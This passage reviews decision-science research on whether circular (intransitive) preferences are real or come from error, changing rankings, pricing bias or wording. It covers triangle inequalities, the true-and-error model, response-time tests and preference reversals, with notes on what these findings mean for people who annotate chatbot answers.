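The adviser's three rankings are the ones that total 1, so the mixture only just passes: 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If instead A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C only 40% of the time, the total is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2, and no mixture of rankings can produce these choices. In such a mixture, B would rank above A at most 20% of the time, and C above B at most 20%. The ranking would therefore be A, B, C at least 60% of the time, so A would have to beat C at least that often.

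Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), who put Tversky's gambles to language models in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, note that passing either test doesn't guarantee passing the other. All four combinations are possible:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 33% | Broken | 1.00, passes |
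| 80% | 80% | 40% | Broken | 1.20, fails |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | Holds | 1.10, fails |
| 73% | 73% | 60% | Holds | 0.86, passes |

The last row is the earlier example that fits the Bradley-Terry model poorly but has no majority cycle. Rankings that change could produce this pattern, so a cyclic component in the log-odds doesn't show that anyone's preferences are circular.

The triangle inequality doesn't allow for errors, so someone with a transitive preference can fail it. For example, a person who always ranks the options A, B, C, but errs 10%, 10% and 30% of the time on the three pairs, would produce exactly the percentages in the third row.

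The 80-80-40 pattern is the strongest evidence of the four because it fails both tests. A fixed ranking with errors can't explain the majority cycle, and changing rankings can't explain the total of 1.2. Changing rankings combined with errors can't explain the pattern either, if errors on a pair are equally likely whichever ranking the person holds. Such errors pull the pair's percentage towards 50%. A over B, B over C and C over A are all above 50% here, so without the errors they would be even higher, and the total would be further above 1.

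A ranking that depends on the pair could still explain the pattern. If the adviser happened to get the choice between A and C mostly on Fridays, her percentages could fail the test, so experimenters randomise the order of the questions. If the pair itself changes what a person pays attention to, as in Tversky's explanation, the preference really is circular.

### What the reanalyses found

Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether choices broke the triangle inequalities by more than chance would explain. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one, but only participant 3 did so significantly (p = 0.01), with participant 6 on the borderline (p = 0.05). Regenwetter and colleagues suggested that the one significant result could be a false alarm, because 18 people had entered the experiment. That is possible, since 18 tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.01 or less by chance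 about one time in six. But participant 3's choices also significantly violate weak stochastic transitivity, and the cycle described earlier has a triangle total of 0.60 + 1.00 − 0.25 = 1.35. Among Tversky's participants, participant 3's choices are the hardest to explain without a circular preference.

The reanalysis also showed why counting cycles is a poor test. Participant 1 violated six of the 20 triangle inequalities and participant 5 violated only one, but the evidence against transitivity was weaker for participant 1 (p = 0.34, compared with 0.20 for participant 5) because all six violations were small.

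They then tested 107 datasets from other studies, each pooling the choices of many people. Twelve broke the inequalities, four of them significantly, about as many as chance would produce. But these datasets show only that a population of transitive people could have made the choices. People with circular preferences in opposite directions would cancel out in the pooled data, so the result is weak evidence about individuals.

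Their own experiment was a better test. It used 18 students, whom they did not select for any pattern of choice. The gambles came in three sets of five, and each student chose between every pair within a set 20 times. One set was Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars, one had gambles with equal average payouts, and one offered prizes such as about 40 film rentals. Counting each student on each set as one case, the choices broke a triangle inequality in 18 of 54 cases. The violation was statistically significant in only two, both from the same student.

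The test may miss real cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 random patterns that no mixture of rankings could produce, and the test rejected 77% of them. It may do worse on the mild, regular pattern that Tversky predicted. Participant 1 took the bigger prize in 75–85% of choices between neighbours, 60–70% between options two steps apart, 40–45% at three steps, and 15% at four. These rates closely match Tversky's pattern, but the test gave a p-value of 0.34.

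### The same percentages from opposite people

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that weak stochastic transitivity is a poor test, but thought that the triangle inequality has the same flaw. Both use only the percentage for each pair, which leaves out which choices occurred together. He described two imaginary people who judge all three pairs once in each of 100 rounds:

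| Choices in a round | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 rounds | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 rounds | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 rounds | 0 |
| Circle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 rounds |
| Reverse circle: B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 rounds |
| **A over B** | 66% | 66% |
| **B over C** | 67% | 66% |
| **A over C** | 33% | 34% |

The first person is transitive in every round and the second in none, but their percentages are almost identical and both pass the triangle inequality. Passing therefore doesn't show that a person's preferences are transitive, although failing does rule out any mixture of rankings.

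Even when the preferences are transitive, the percentages don't show which rankings the person uses or how often. With three options, if every pair splits 50–50, the person might alternate between one ranking and its reverse, or use all six rankings equally often. A developer who wanted to serve both sides of the split couldn't tell from the percentages which rankings to serve.

Birnbaum's solution is to analyse the choices of each round together. In a companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), Regenwetter and colleagues gave a practical reason for not doing so. Five options form ten pairs, so the choices in one round can form 1,024 patterns. Describing how often each pattern occurs takes 1,023 numbers, compared with ten for the percentages, and a person who completes 20 rounds shows at most 20 of the patterns. Birnbaum's method can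 no longer settle the question for Tversky's participants, because the surviving records contain only percentages.

### Are repeated choices independent?

Birnbaum also objected that the significance test treats a person's choices as independent, with the same probabilities throughout the experiment. In the new experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, he found that 15 of the 18 students chose more similarly in rounds close together than in rounds far apart. Independent choices with fixed probabilities would not produce that trend. He prefers the true-and-error model, which assumes that a person holds one set of preferences throughout a round and makes independent errors.

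Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the original analysis in *Reply*. They counted how often each student switched between successive judgments of the same pair. About 3% of their 540 tests found a significant departure from independence, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. This makes strong dependence between successive judgments unlikely. The result is weaker evidence against slow drift, because each test used only 20 choices, whereas Birnbaum's comparison combined all the pairs.

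Cha and colleagues also pointed out that the inequality doesn't require independence or fixed probabilities. If someone's ranking drifts during an experiment, the overall percentages still come from a mixture of rankings, as long as each pair comes up evenly throughout. Dependence can make the p-values inaccurate, but the reasoning behind the test still holds. Birnbaum's objection about the two imaginary people is more serious because it would apply even with unlimited data.

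### Where the dispute stood

Both sides agreed that a majority cycle in one person's choices doesn't prove a circular preference, and that the existing evidence for such preferences was weak. In an earlier experiment with 327 people, Birnbaum and a colleague had estimated that only about 1% were truly intransitive on a set of three gambles like Tversky's. The two sides disagreed about what data a better test would need.

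Birnbaum still suspected that a few of Tversky's participants had real cycles, and found a possible new case among the 18 students. This student took the bigger prize in 80–90% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but in only 20% of choices between gambles three steps apart. The full cycle appeared in 12 of 20 rounds. Independent choices from changing rankings would produce it in at most 32% of rounds on average, so the probability of seeing it in 12 or more would be below 1%. But Birnbaum had 18 students to look through and five ways to pick the four gambles, so one such case may be luck.

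Birnbaum also doubted Tversky's explanation. Someone who follows the lexicographic rule should ignore the chance of winning the larger amount when it is the same in both gambles. In the earlier experiment, one gamble paid $4.25 or $3.25, and the other paid $7.25 or $1.25. An estimated 95% of people preferred the first gamble when the chance of the larger amount was 5% in both, but only 7% did when it was 95%. He thought any real cycles more likely arose because two nearly equal discs looked identical.

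Later work by Ranyard and colleagues is more favourable to Tversky. They analysed his experiment and four replications using a model in which preference for the bigger prize changes steadily with the number of steps between gambles, which makes it better at detecting a mild but regular pattern like participant 1's. Three of the replications, with 77 people in total, did not select participants based on their choices. For 19 of the 77, the best-supported model violated both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, and for another 12 it violated only weak stochastic transitivity.

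The 19 are much better evidence than the 12, whose percentages could have come from changing rankings. None of the 19 were among the students Regenwetter and colleagues tested, which helps explain why that team found so little evidence of circular preferences. Ranyard and colleagues didn't compare their model with an equally specific model of changing rankings, so their method may favour circular preferences somewhat. But earlier comparisons without their model also gave strong evidence against the triangle inequality for about a quarter of the people in the replications. On present evidence, a minority of people probably do have circular preferences among gambles designed to produce them. These experiments can't show how often such preferences arise among options that nobody has arranged in small, opposing steps.

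## Can repeated choices and response times separate error from real cycles?

Errors, changing rankings and circular preferences can all produce the same choice percentages. Researchers have therefore also examined which choices a person repeats together and how long each choice takes.

### Asking every pair twice

Birnbaum and others use the true-and-error model, which assumes that each person has a true preference on each of three pairs. These preferences can form eight patterns, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. The model also assumes that a person's choice on each pair departs from the true preference with some probability below one half, that this error rate can differ between pairs, and that errors are independent. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives misreading, faulty memory and pressing the wrong button as examples of error.

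The experimenter asks about every pair at least twice in a short session, with other questions in between. The model assumes that true preferences stay fixed within a session but may change between sessions.

Let the error rates be e₁ for A against B, e₂ for B against C, and e₃ for A against C. Now take the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. Someone who truly ranks A, B, C shows this cycle in one round with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃, because it takes an error on the last pair only. Someone whose true preferences form the cycle shows it with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃). The other six patterns have similar products, with 1 − e for each pair on which the pattern agrees with the cycle and e for each pair on which it doesn't. If p₁ to p₈ are the shares of people with each pattern, and q₁ to q₈ are the products:

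P(cycle in one round) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p₈q₈

P(same cycle in both rounds) = p₁q₁² + p₂q₂² + … + p₈q₈²

Each product is squared because a person keeps the same true pattern in the second round but makes new errors. This is why the second round is so informative:

| Among 1,000 people | Cycle in the first round | Same cycle in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All rank A, B, C, with 20% errors | 128 | 16 |
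| 12.8% truly cycle, with no errors | 128 | 128 |
| 10% truly cycle and the rest rank A, B, C, with 20% errors | 166 | 41 |

After one round, the first two populations show this cycle equally often. After two rounds, it's eight times as common in the second population as in the first. In the third row, only 26 of the 41 people who repeat the cycle truly hold it, so repeating it doesn't prove that an individual holds it.

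In general, one round gives the frequencies of eight patterns, which is too little to estimate three error rates and eight shares. Two rounds give 64 combinations. The error rate for each pair comes mainly from how often people reverse their choice on that pair within a session, by the same arithmetic as for test-retest agreement. To test transitivity, the researcher refits the model with the shares of the two cycles set to zero and checks whether the fit is significantly worse.

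### How unequal errors misled earlier tests

Unequal error rates can make cycles in one direction clearly outnumber cycles in the other, even when people's preferences are transitive. Researchers used to count the cycles in each direction and treat such an imbalance as a sign of intransitive preferences. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, credits Sopher and Gigliotti with pointing out this problem in 1993. They had replicated experiments that seemed to show intransitive choices, and found that transitive preferences with random errors could account for the results.

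Unequal error rates can change which cycle is more common. If 100 people all rank A, B, C but err 10% of the time on A against B, 30% on B against C and 40% on A against C, about 25 of them will show the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, and about 2 will show the reverse. If the A-B and A-C error rates are swapped, the numbers become about 4 and 11.

In 2010, Day and Loomes offered people gambles that ranged from risky to safe, then gambles with the same prizes but a quarter of the chance of winning. One cycle outnumbered the other by 10 to 4 with the original gambles but trailed by 3 to 14 with the new ones. Birnbaum shows that people with transitive preferences could produce nearly the same numbers if they erred 20% of the time and switched from preferring safer gambles to preferring riskier ones.

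Birnbaum and Schmidt argued in 2008 that researchers need to measure error rates without first assuming that preferences are transitive or that all pairs have the same error rate. A researcher who fits the best ranking and treats every choice that contradicts it as an error will mistake real cycles for errors.

### Few true cycles in one experiment, more in another

Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, tested a theory about how cycles might arise. People may notice that one gamble is plainly better when the comparison is simple, but miss it when the comparison is complicated. One set of gambles was:

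| Gamble | Possible prizes |
|---|---|
| Best | $96 (90%), $14 (5%), $12 (5%) |
| Middle | $96 (90%), $12 (10%) |
| Worst | $96 (85%), $90 (5%), $12 (10%) |

In the first round, people chose the worst gamble over the best about 64% of the time. If they had made both simpler comparisons correctly, their choices would have formed a cycle. Each round also contained a second set of gambles, built in the same way, as the repeat.

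Of 100 people, 13 showed the predicted cycle with the first set and 17 with the second, but only 3 with both. Under the model, an estimated 8% truly had this cyclic preference, with a 95% interval from 0 to 21%, so the result was compatible with no true cycles. By the last round the estimate was 0, with an upper limit of 5%. The theory failed partly because most people also chose the worst gamble over the middle one, which made their ranking consistent.

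Birnbaum's 2021 experiment used gambles with no plainly best option. The prize depended on the colour of a marble, with all three colours equally likely. One of the four sets was:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

Gamble X pays more than Y on two colours, Y pays more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. Someone who always picks the gamble that wins on more colours will therefore choose in a cycle.

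Each student completed 30 sessions within two hours and judged every pair twice per session, for a total of 60 judgments per pair. After excluding two students who answered almost at random, Birnbaum found significant evidence of intransitive preferences in 7 of the remaining 22. At the strict threshold he used, three or more false positives would occur in only about one in a thousand experiments like this one. An estimated 14% of true preference patterns were cycles, and 20 of the 22 students were transitive most of the time.

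One student mostly gave transitive answers at first, but switched to the colour-counting cycle after session 21 and always followed it in the last eight sessions. On one set of gambles, this student's overall percentages were 45% for X over Y, 100% for Y over Z and 33% for Z over X. These percentages contain no majority cycle and easily pass the triangle inequality, so tests that use only percentages would miss the change. Three of the seven students with significant cycles passed the triangle inequality on every set.

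### Why the results differ

The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The 100 people in the 2016 study completed an average of about 30 rounds each, and Birnbaum and colleagues also analysed each person separately. Only one person showed clear evidence of the predicted cycle.

The choice of gambles is a better explanation. In the 2016 study, a cycle required people to overlook that one gamble was better, and they made this mistake less often with practice. They chose the worst gamble over the best about 47% of the time in the last round, down from 64%. In the 2021 study, practice could strengthen a cycle because counting colours is a workable rule and no choice exposes it as a mistake. Tying all the prizes to one marble also made the gambles easy to compare colour by colour.

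Seemingly small changes in presentation can greatly change the estimated share of people who hold a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna had earlier offered 100 people the same prizes in pounds, but with a separate draw for each gamble. For X, Y and Z, 26 people made the opposite cycle (Y over X, Z over Y, X over Z) in both rounds, and Birnbaum's reanalysis estimated that 51% truly held it. In the 2021 experiment, the estimate for this cycle was 2%.

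The 51% is uncertain, however, because the model assumes stable preferences and fitted these data poorly. The number of people who made this cycle fell from 59 in the first round to 39 in the second, perhaps because they had to rank the three gambles between rounds. The reanalysis found convincing evidence of true cycles in three of the 11 sets of gambles.

Birnbaum accepts that the design may have created some of the cycles in 2021. Students who face the same kind of choice hundreds of times may settle on a rule they wouldn't otherwise use, and an annotator who judges hundreds of chatbot answers could do the same.

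### Consistent mistakes and fast-changing rankings

The true-and-error model treats any choice a person repeats within a session as a true preference, even if the person made the same mistake twice. The 2021 experiment included check questions in which one gamble was at least as good on every colour and better on some. Five of the 22 students usually chose the worse gamble, and two of them did so every time. These two made the same choice in 99% of the repeated pairs. They had apparently adopted a rule of taking the gamble with the smaller spread of prizes, and the model can't show whether they would have kept to it had they noticed that it led them to choose worse gambles.

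A ranking that changes between questions causes a different problem. Suppose the adviser from the earlier example switched at random among her three rankings before every choice. She would make each choice in the cycle two-thirds of the time, independently of her other choices. A person with a circular preference who errs a third of the time on every pair would produce statistically identical data, so running more rounds wouldn't tell them apart. Because the model assumes that preferences don't change within a session, fitting it would wrongly indicate that the adviser has a circular preference, even though she never has one.

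Birnbaum replies that people don't change their preferences this quickly. In the 2021 experiment, students reversed 13.5% of their choices within a session and 18.1% between sessions, and most were less consistent the further apart the sessions were. That is good evidence against random switching before every choice, at least for gambles. The evidence is weaker for annotators, because their criterion may depend on the answer they just read.

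### How response times can reveal a preference

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to deal with changing rankings and errors together. They rely on the well-established findings that people choose less consistently and take longer when they are close to indifferent.

In this model, each choice depends on a momentary leaning, which is the person's underlying preference plus random noise that averages zero. The leaning's direction determines which option the person chooses, and the stronger it is, the faster they choose. The noise distribution can have almost any shape and can differ between pairs of options. The underlying preferences can be circular or transitive.

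Let p_A be the share of choices between A and B in which the person picks A, and let F_A(t) be the share of those A choices that the person makes within t seconds. Define p_B and F_B(t) in the same way for B. The data reveal a preference for A if this holds at every time t:

p_A × F_A(t) ≥ p_B × F_B(t)

The preference is strict if the left side is larger for at least one t. In other words, wherever the researcher sets a deadline, the person must have chosen A at least as often as B within it. Here are two invented people who each choose A in 12 of 20 decisions:

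| Deadline | First person: A, B | Second person: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |
| 2 seconds | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |
| 3 seconds | 10, 6 | 9, 7 |
| 4 seconds | 12, 8 | 12, 8 |

The first person meets the condition at every deadline shown. At two seconds, for example, the left side is 0.6 × 7/12 = 0.35 and the right side is 0.4 × 3/8 = 0.15. If A stays level or ahead at the times in between, the data reveal a preference for A. The second person fails it at one second, where B leads by 3 to 1, so their 60% majority for A is inconclusive.

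The condition works because a choice meets the deadline exactly when the leaning exceeds a certain strength. If leanings above each possible strength are at least as common towards A as towards B, the average leaning can't be towards B. The noise averages zero, so the average leaning is the underlying preference.

The adviser's choices would fail this test. Two of her rankings put A one place above B, and the third puts B two places above A. If a gap of two places produces a stronger leaning than a gap of one, she picks B less often than A but faster, so the data don't reveal a preference for A.

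The same reasoning applies to any mixture of rankings based on scores. The average of several score differences equals the difference between the average scores, so these averages can't form a cycle. If the model's assumptions hold and the data reveal every preference in a cycle, neither errors nor changing rankings can explain the cycle.

In one experiment, two of the participants chose between gambles that ranged from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400. Participant 26's majority choices formed a cycle, with majorities of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the response times did not reveal the last preference. Participant 27's choices formed a different cycle, with majorities of 65%, 90% and 60%, and the data revealed all three preferences.

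### What the 19% and 14% mean

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing datasets, one with 60 people (Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2015) and one with 30 (Kalenscher and colleagues, 2010). A potential cycle is any loop of three or more gambles for which people judged every neighbouring pair. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) reported these averages across people in an earlier version of the paper:

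| | 60 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per pair | 12 in each of four conditions | 20 |
| Choice pairs with a revealed preference | 57% | 77% |
| Potential cycles with every preference revealed | 21% | 54% |
| Of those, share that are intransitive | 19% | 14% |

The 19% and 14% are therefore shares of the potential cycles in which the method revealed every preference, not of people or of all potential cycles. Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly 4% of all potential cycles in the first dataset and 8% in the second.

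Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat the intransitive cases as a lower bound on true cycles and see little reason to expect a different rate among the unrevealed cases. Their conclusion that no transitive model with noise can explain the data is too strong, because the theorem applies to long-run frequencies and the datasets contain only 12 or 20 choices per pair.

Consider someone with no preference who tosses a coin for every choice. If we sort 20 such choices from fastest to slowest and keep a running count, one option stays level or ahead throughout about 35% of the time. With 12 choices it happens about 45% of the time. In each case, the method would report a preference that doesn't exist. When coin tosses reveal all three preferences in a triple, a quarter of those triples will be circular. (The published procedure smooths the response times first, so its exact rates would differ.)

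In the larger dataset, 57% of pairs had a revealed preference, not far above the 45% expected from coin tosses, so some of its cycles may well come from people who were close to indifferent. The smaller dataset is better evidence of real cycles, because 77% of its pairs had a revealed preference, compared with 35% expected from coin tosses.

The most common cycles could reflect either real preferences or error. In the larger dataset, the ten most common all involved the gambles with the smallest differences in prize. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues interpret this as people accepting a series of small trade-offs and then rejecting the combined one, much as Tversky proposed. But small differences also bring people closer to indifference, where false cycles are most likely. The most common cycle of three also ran in the opposite direction to Tversky's, with people preferring the better chance when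 the gambles differed slightly and the bigger prize when they differed more.

### Do the assumptions hold for long answers?

Several results support the link between slow choices and weak preferences. Alós-Ferrer, Granic and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people took significantly longer over choices that contradicted the values they had put on the same gambles. In the kidney study described earlier, people changed their answers more often on comparisons they had deliberated over longer.

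But errors can also be fast. The 2016 study of plainly better gambles included a version that laid out the prizes so that the better gamble was easy to spot. The true-and-error model attributed every choice of the worse gamble in this version to error. In the first round, these errors took a median of 7.2 seconds in one set, compared with 11.0 seconds for correct choices. Errors were also faster in the other set and in the last round. However, only 2 to 11 people erred in each case, and they may have been fast on every choice.

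Practice also shortens response times. In that study, they typically fell from about 10 seconds in the first round to between 2 and 4 in the last. If an annotator prefers A at first and B later, the B choices will be faster just because they came later. The method could then indicate a preference for B even if the annotator had preferred A as strongly and for as long as B.

Each gamble in the two datasets had one prize and one probability, and people often had at most four seconds to choose. Two page-long chatbot answers take minutes to read, and reading time depends on interruptions, tiredness and familiarity with the subject as well as on preference. If this variation is much larger than the time spent deciding, choices of A and choices of B will have the same distribution of response times. The two F terms then cancel, and the condition becomes p_A ≥ p_B, which any majority for A satisfies.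 Every majority cycle would then count as real under this method, including the adviser's.

Annotators who skim create the opposite problem. Someone may quickly pick a confident-sounding answer, but choose the other one whenever they read closely enough to spot a factual error. The method then gives priority to the fast choices, even though they are less considered.

Developers could reduce the effect of reading time by letting annotators read both answers first and starting the clock when the question appears. But for annotators who had already decided while reading, the response time would measure only how fast they can click.

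## Do preference reversals come from cycles or from how the question is put?

The experiments so far only asked people to choose. Annotators often score answers one at a time, and their scores can contradict their choices. In this kind of contradiction, called a preference reversal, people choose one option but give the other a higher price or rating. A reversal may reveal a circular preference, or it may mean that choosing and scoring bring out different preferences, neither of them circular.

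### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to produce this conflict. The two bets in a pair had the same or nearly the same average payout, for example:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | $4 (99%) | $1 (1%) | $3.95 |
| Long shot | $16 (33%) | $2 (67%) | $3.94 |

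Students first chose a bet from each pair, then saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. Pooling all the choices in each experiment gives these rates:

| Experiment | Students | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
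|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real payouts | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Each figure is a share of the cases in which students made that choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who set a price start from the prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough. In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth, while those for safer bets were 7 cents too low. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the chances directly. One student said the value of the long shot changed when it appeared alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

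Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether errors could explain the reversals. In their error model, one preference determines both the choice and the prices, but people err at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. If p is the probability that someone really prefers the safer bet, the three experiments give values of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 for p(1 − p). This product can't exceed 0.25, so the model can't fit the data exactly.

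They then tried the closest possible case, p = 0.5, which predicts equal numbers of both kinds of reversal, and rejected that too. This test is less general, because errors can produce more of one kind of reversal than the other if most people share a preference. If 90% of people preferred the long shot, made pricing errors only 2% of the time, and chose between the bets at random, 44% of all pairs would show the expected reversal and 6% the opposite one, close to the 42.5% and 3.1% in the first experiment. But the students don't seem to have chosen at random. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), their preference for the safer bet averaged 3.10 when their prices contradicted it and 3.06 when their prices agreed.

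### Incentives did not remove the effect

Economists had reason to suspect that people were careless because little was at stake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), Grether and Plott tried to remove the effect. They paid one group according to its decisions and gave another a fixed sum. Among people who chose the safer bet, the reversal rate was 56% with fixed pay and 70% with incentives. Grether and Plott also suspected that the word "selling" made people bargain, but the reversals persisted when they instead asked some participants for the amount of money that was exactly as good as the bet.

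Repeated trading is more effective at reducing reversals. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people price bets in an auction where the second-highest bid set the price. By the fifth round, the expected reversals were no more common than the opposite ones. When people set prices without other bidders, the results were similar to the auction's in the first round but differed by the fifth. Annotators who score chatbot answers normally get no market feedback, so the auction result gives little reason to expect their reversals to fade with practice.

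### How a cash amount separates the explanations

Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. If both prices reflect the person's preferences, they prefer the long shot to $5 in cash, $5 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot, which is a cycle. But the $6 may be an overestimate. If the person would rather have $5 than the long shot, their ranking could be $5, then the safer bet, then the long shot, with no cycle.

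Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman settled the matter by asking for the missing choices. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), people chose between the two bets, priced both, and also chose between each bet and a fixed amount of cash. The analysis used reversals in which the cash amount lay between the two prices, as $5 does here. Each such reversal has one of four explanations:

| Long shot or cash | Safer bet or cash | Explanation | Share of reversals |
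|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | Circular preference | 10.0% |
| Cash | Cash | Long shot priced too high | 65.5% |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Safer bet priced too low | 6.1% |
| Cash | Safer bet | Both prices wrong | 18.4% |

In the last three rows, the choices form a consistent ranking and contradict only the prices. About 90% of the reversals therefore came from pricing. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden point out in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (1991) that the study included one large sample with real incentives and one without, and that the two did not differ systematically.

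Even the 10% may overestimate how common circular preferences are. An error on the choice between the long shot and cash turns the pattern in the second row into the one in the first. An error rate of about 13% on that choice would be enough to produce the entire 10%.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman explain the overpricing by compatibility, the idea that an attribute counts for more when the response uses the same units. A price and a prize are both amounts of money, so the prize has more influence on prices than on choices.

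Noise may still contribute. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that people chose more slowly when their prices contradicted their choices, and attribute their results to imprecise evaluations together with overpricing. If someone only slightly prefers the safer bet, overpricing the long shot by a small amount is enough to produce a reversal.

### Regret and cycles without prices

*Preference Reversal* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1989) reproduced the reversal pattern using choices alone, so pricing errors can't explain the cycles it found. Regret theory predicts these cycles. In this theory, people compare what each option would pay in the same circumstances and give large differences more than proportional weight, because missing out on a much larger prize causes disproportionate regret.

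The 1991 experiment tested the prediction with sets of three gambles. Each participant had a sealed, numbered ticket that determined the payout. One set was:

| Gamble | First 40% of tickets | Next 30% | Last 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £3 | £3 |
| B | £7.50 | £7.50 | £1 |
| C | £5 | £5 | £5 |

Suppose that an advantage counts as the square of the difference in pounds, multiplied by its probability:

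- **A or B:** A's advantages are worth 0.4 × 2.5² + 0.3 × 2² = 3.7, and B's is worth 0.3 × 4.5² = 6.1. The person chooses B.
- **B or C:** B's advantages are worth 0.7 × 2.5² = 4.4, and C's is worth 0.3 × 4² = 4.8. The person chooses C.
- **C or A:** C's advantages are worth 0.6 × 2² = 2.4, and A's is worth 0.4 × 5² = 10. The person chooses A.

The person prefers A to £5 for certain, £5 for certain to B, and B to A, which is a cycle. This cycle would also produce a standard reversal, because the person should price A above £5 and B below it, yet they choose B over A.

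Of 100 people offered this set, 28 made the predicted cycle and one made the opposite cycle. In the whole experiment, 200 people each judged five sets. Ninety-eight made cycles only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction, and 11 in both. The other 72 made no cycles. Participants usually saw all three choices from a set on one sheet and could revise them, which should have reduced mistakes.

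As shown earlier, random error produces one cycle more often than the other when people share a ranking or err more often on some pairs. Loomes and colleagues expected errors to produce both cycles equally often, so they concluded that random error could not explain the imbalance. In their study, the choices of 54 people fit one of the three rankings that a single error can turn into the predicted cycle, compared with 17 for the opposite cycle.

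But errors would have to be frequent to explain a rate of 28%. If everyone had transitive preferences and erred equally often on all three pairs, neither cycle could exceed about 15% in the long run. With unequal error rates, people would have to err at least 28% of the time on one of the pairs. That is possible for close calls, but the experiment didn't repeat any choices, so it couldn't measure the error rates.

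Later experiments confirmed the imbalance but did not settle its cause. *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* replicated the pattern, but found more cycles and a greater imbalance when a table lined up the payouts than when each option was described separately. Regret theory alone also does not easily explain the opposite imbalances described earlier, which *Conflicting violations of transitivity and where they may lead us* (Day and Loomes, 2010) reported. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) saw no consensus that any situation produces substantial violations of transitivity.

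The effect of the table matters most for annotation. If regret causes the cycles, it appears to do so most when the display leads people to compare options point by point, so even a real cycle can depend on how the question is put.

### Judging options together or apart

Choosing and pricing differ in two ways: the kind of response, and whether people see both options. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the response the same and varied only what people saw. The participants, 116 students, imagined looking for a second-hand music dictionary and stated how much they would pay. Some saw two dictionaries side by side, and the others saw only one:

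| Dictionary | Average offer when seen together | Average offer when seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $19 | $24 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $27 | $20 |

The difference between the two offers in the last column could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change between the two columns is significant (p < 0.001). Compatibility can't explain this change, because everyone answered in dollars.

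Hsee proposes that some attributes are hard to evaluate in isolation. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. The number of entries therefore has little effect on how students value a dictionary until they can compare it with another.

A second experiment tested this explanation by measuring how easily people could evaluate each attribute. Students set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in the required language, and the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students rated how well they understood what the figures meant from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), averaging 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs. As predicted, students who saw only one candidate offered more if that candidate had the better grades, while those who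 saw both offered more to the one with more experience.

Judging options separately can lead to clear mistakes. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who each saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Comparing them helped because the larger set contained everything in the smaller one, whereas either preference between the dictionaries could be reasonable.

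### The same outcomes in different words

Wording can reverse a preference even when the options and the method of answering stay the same. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports an experiment in which people chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same programmes described by deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

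Of the 152 people who read about lives saved, 72% chose the first programme, compared with 22% of the 155 who read about deaths. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have changed their choice with the wording. An error rate that is the same for both wordings can't produce this shift. The shift isn't evidence of a cycle either, because each person could have a consistent ranking under each wording.

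If annotators' rankings depend on the wording, a dataset that mixes wordings is a mixture of orders and can still contain cycles.
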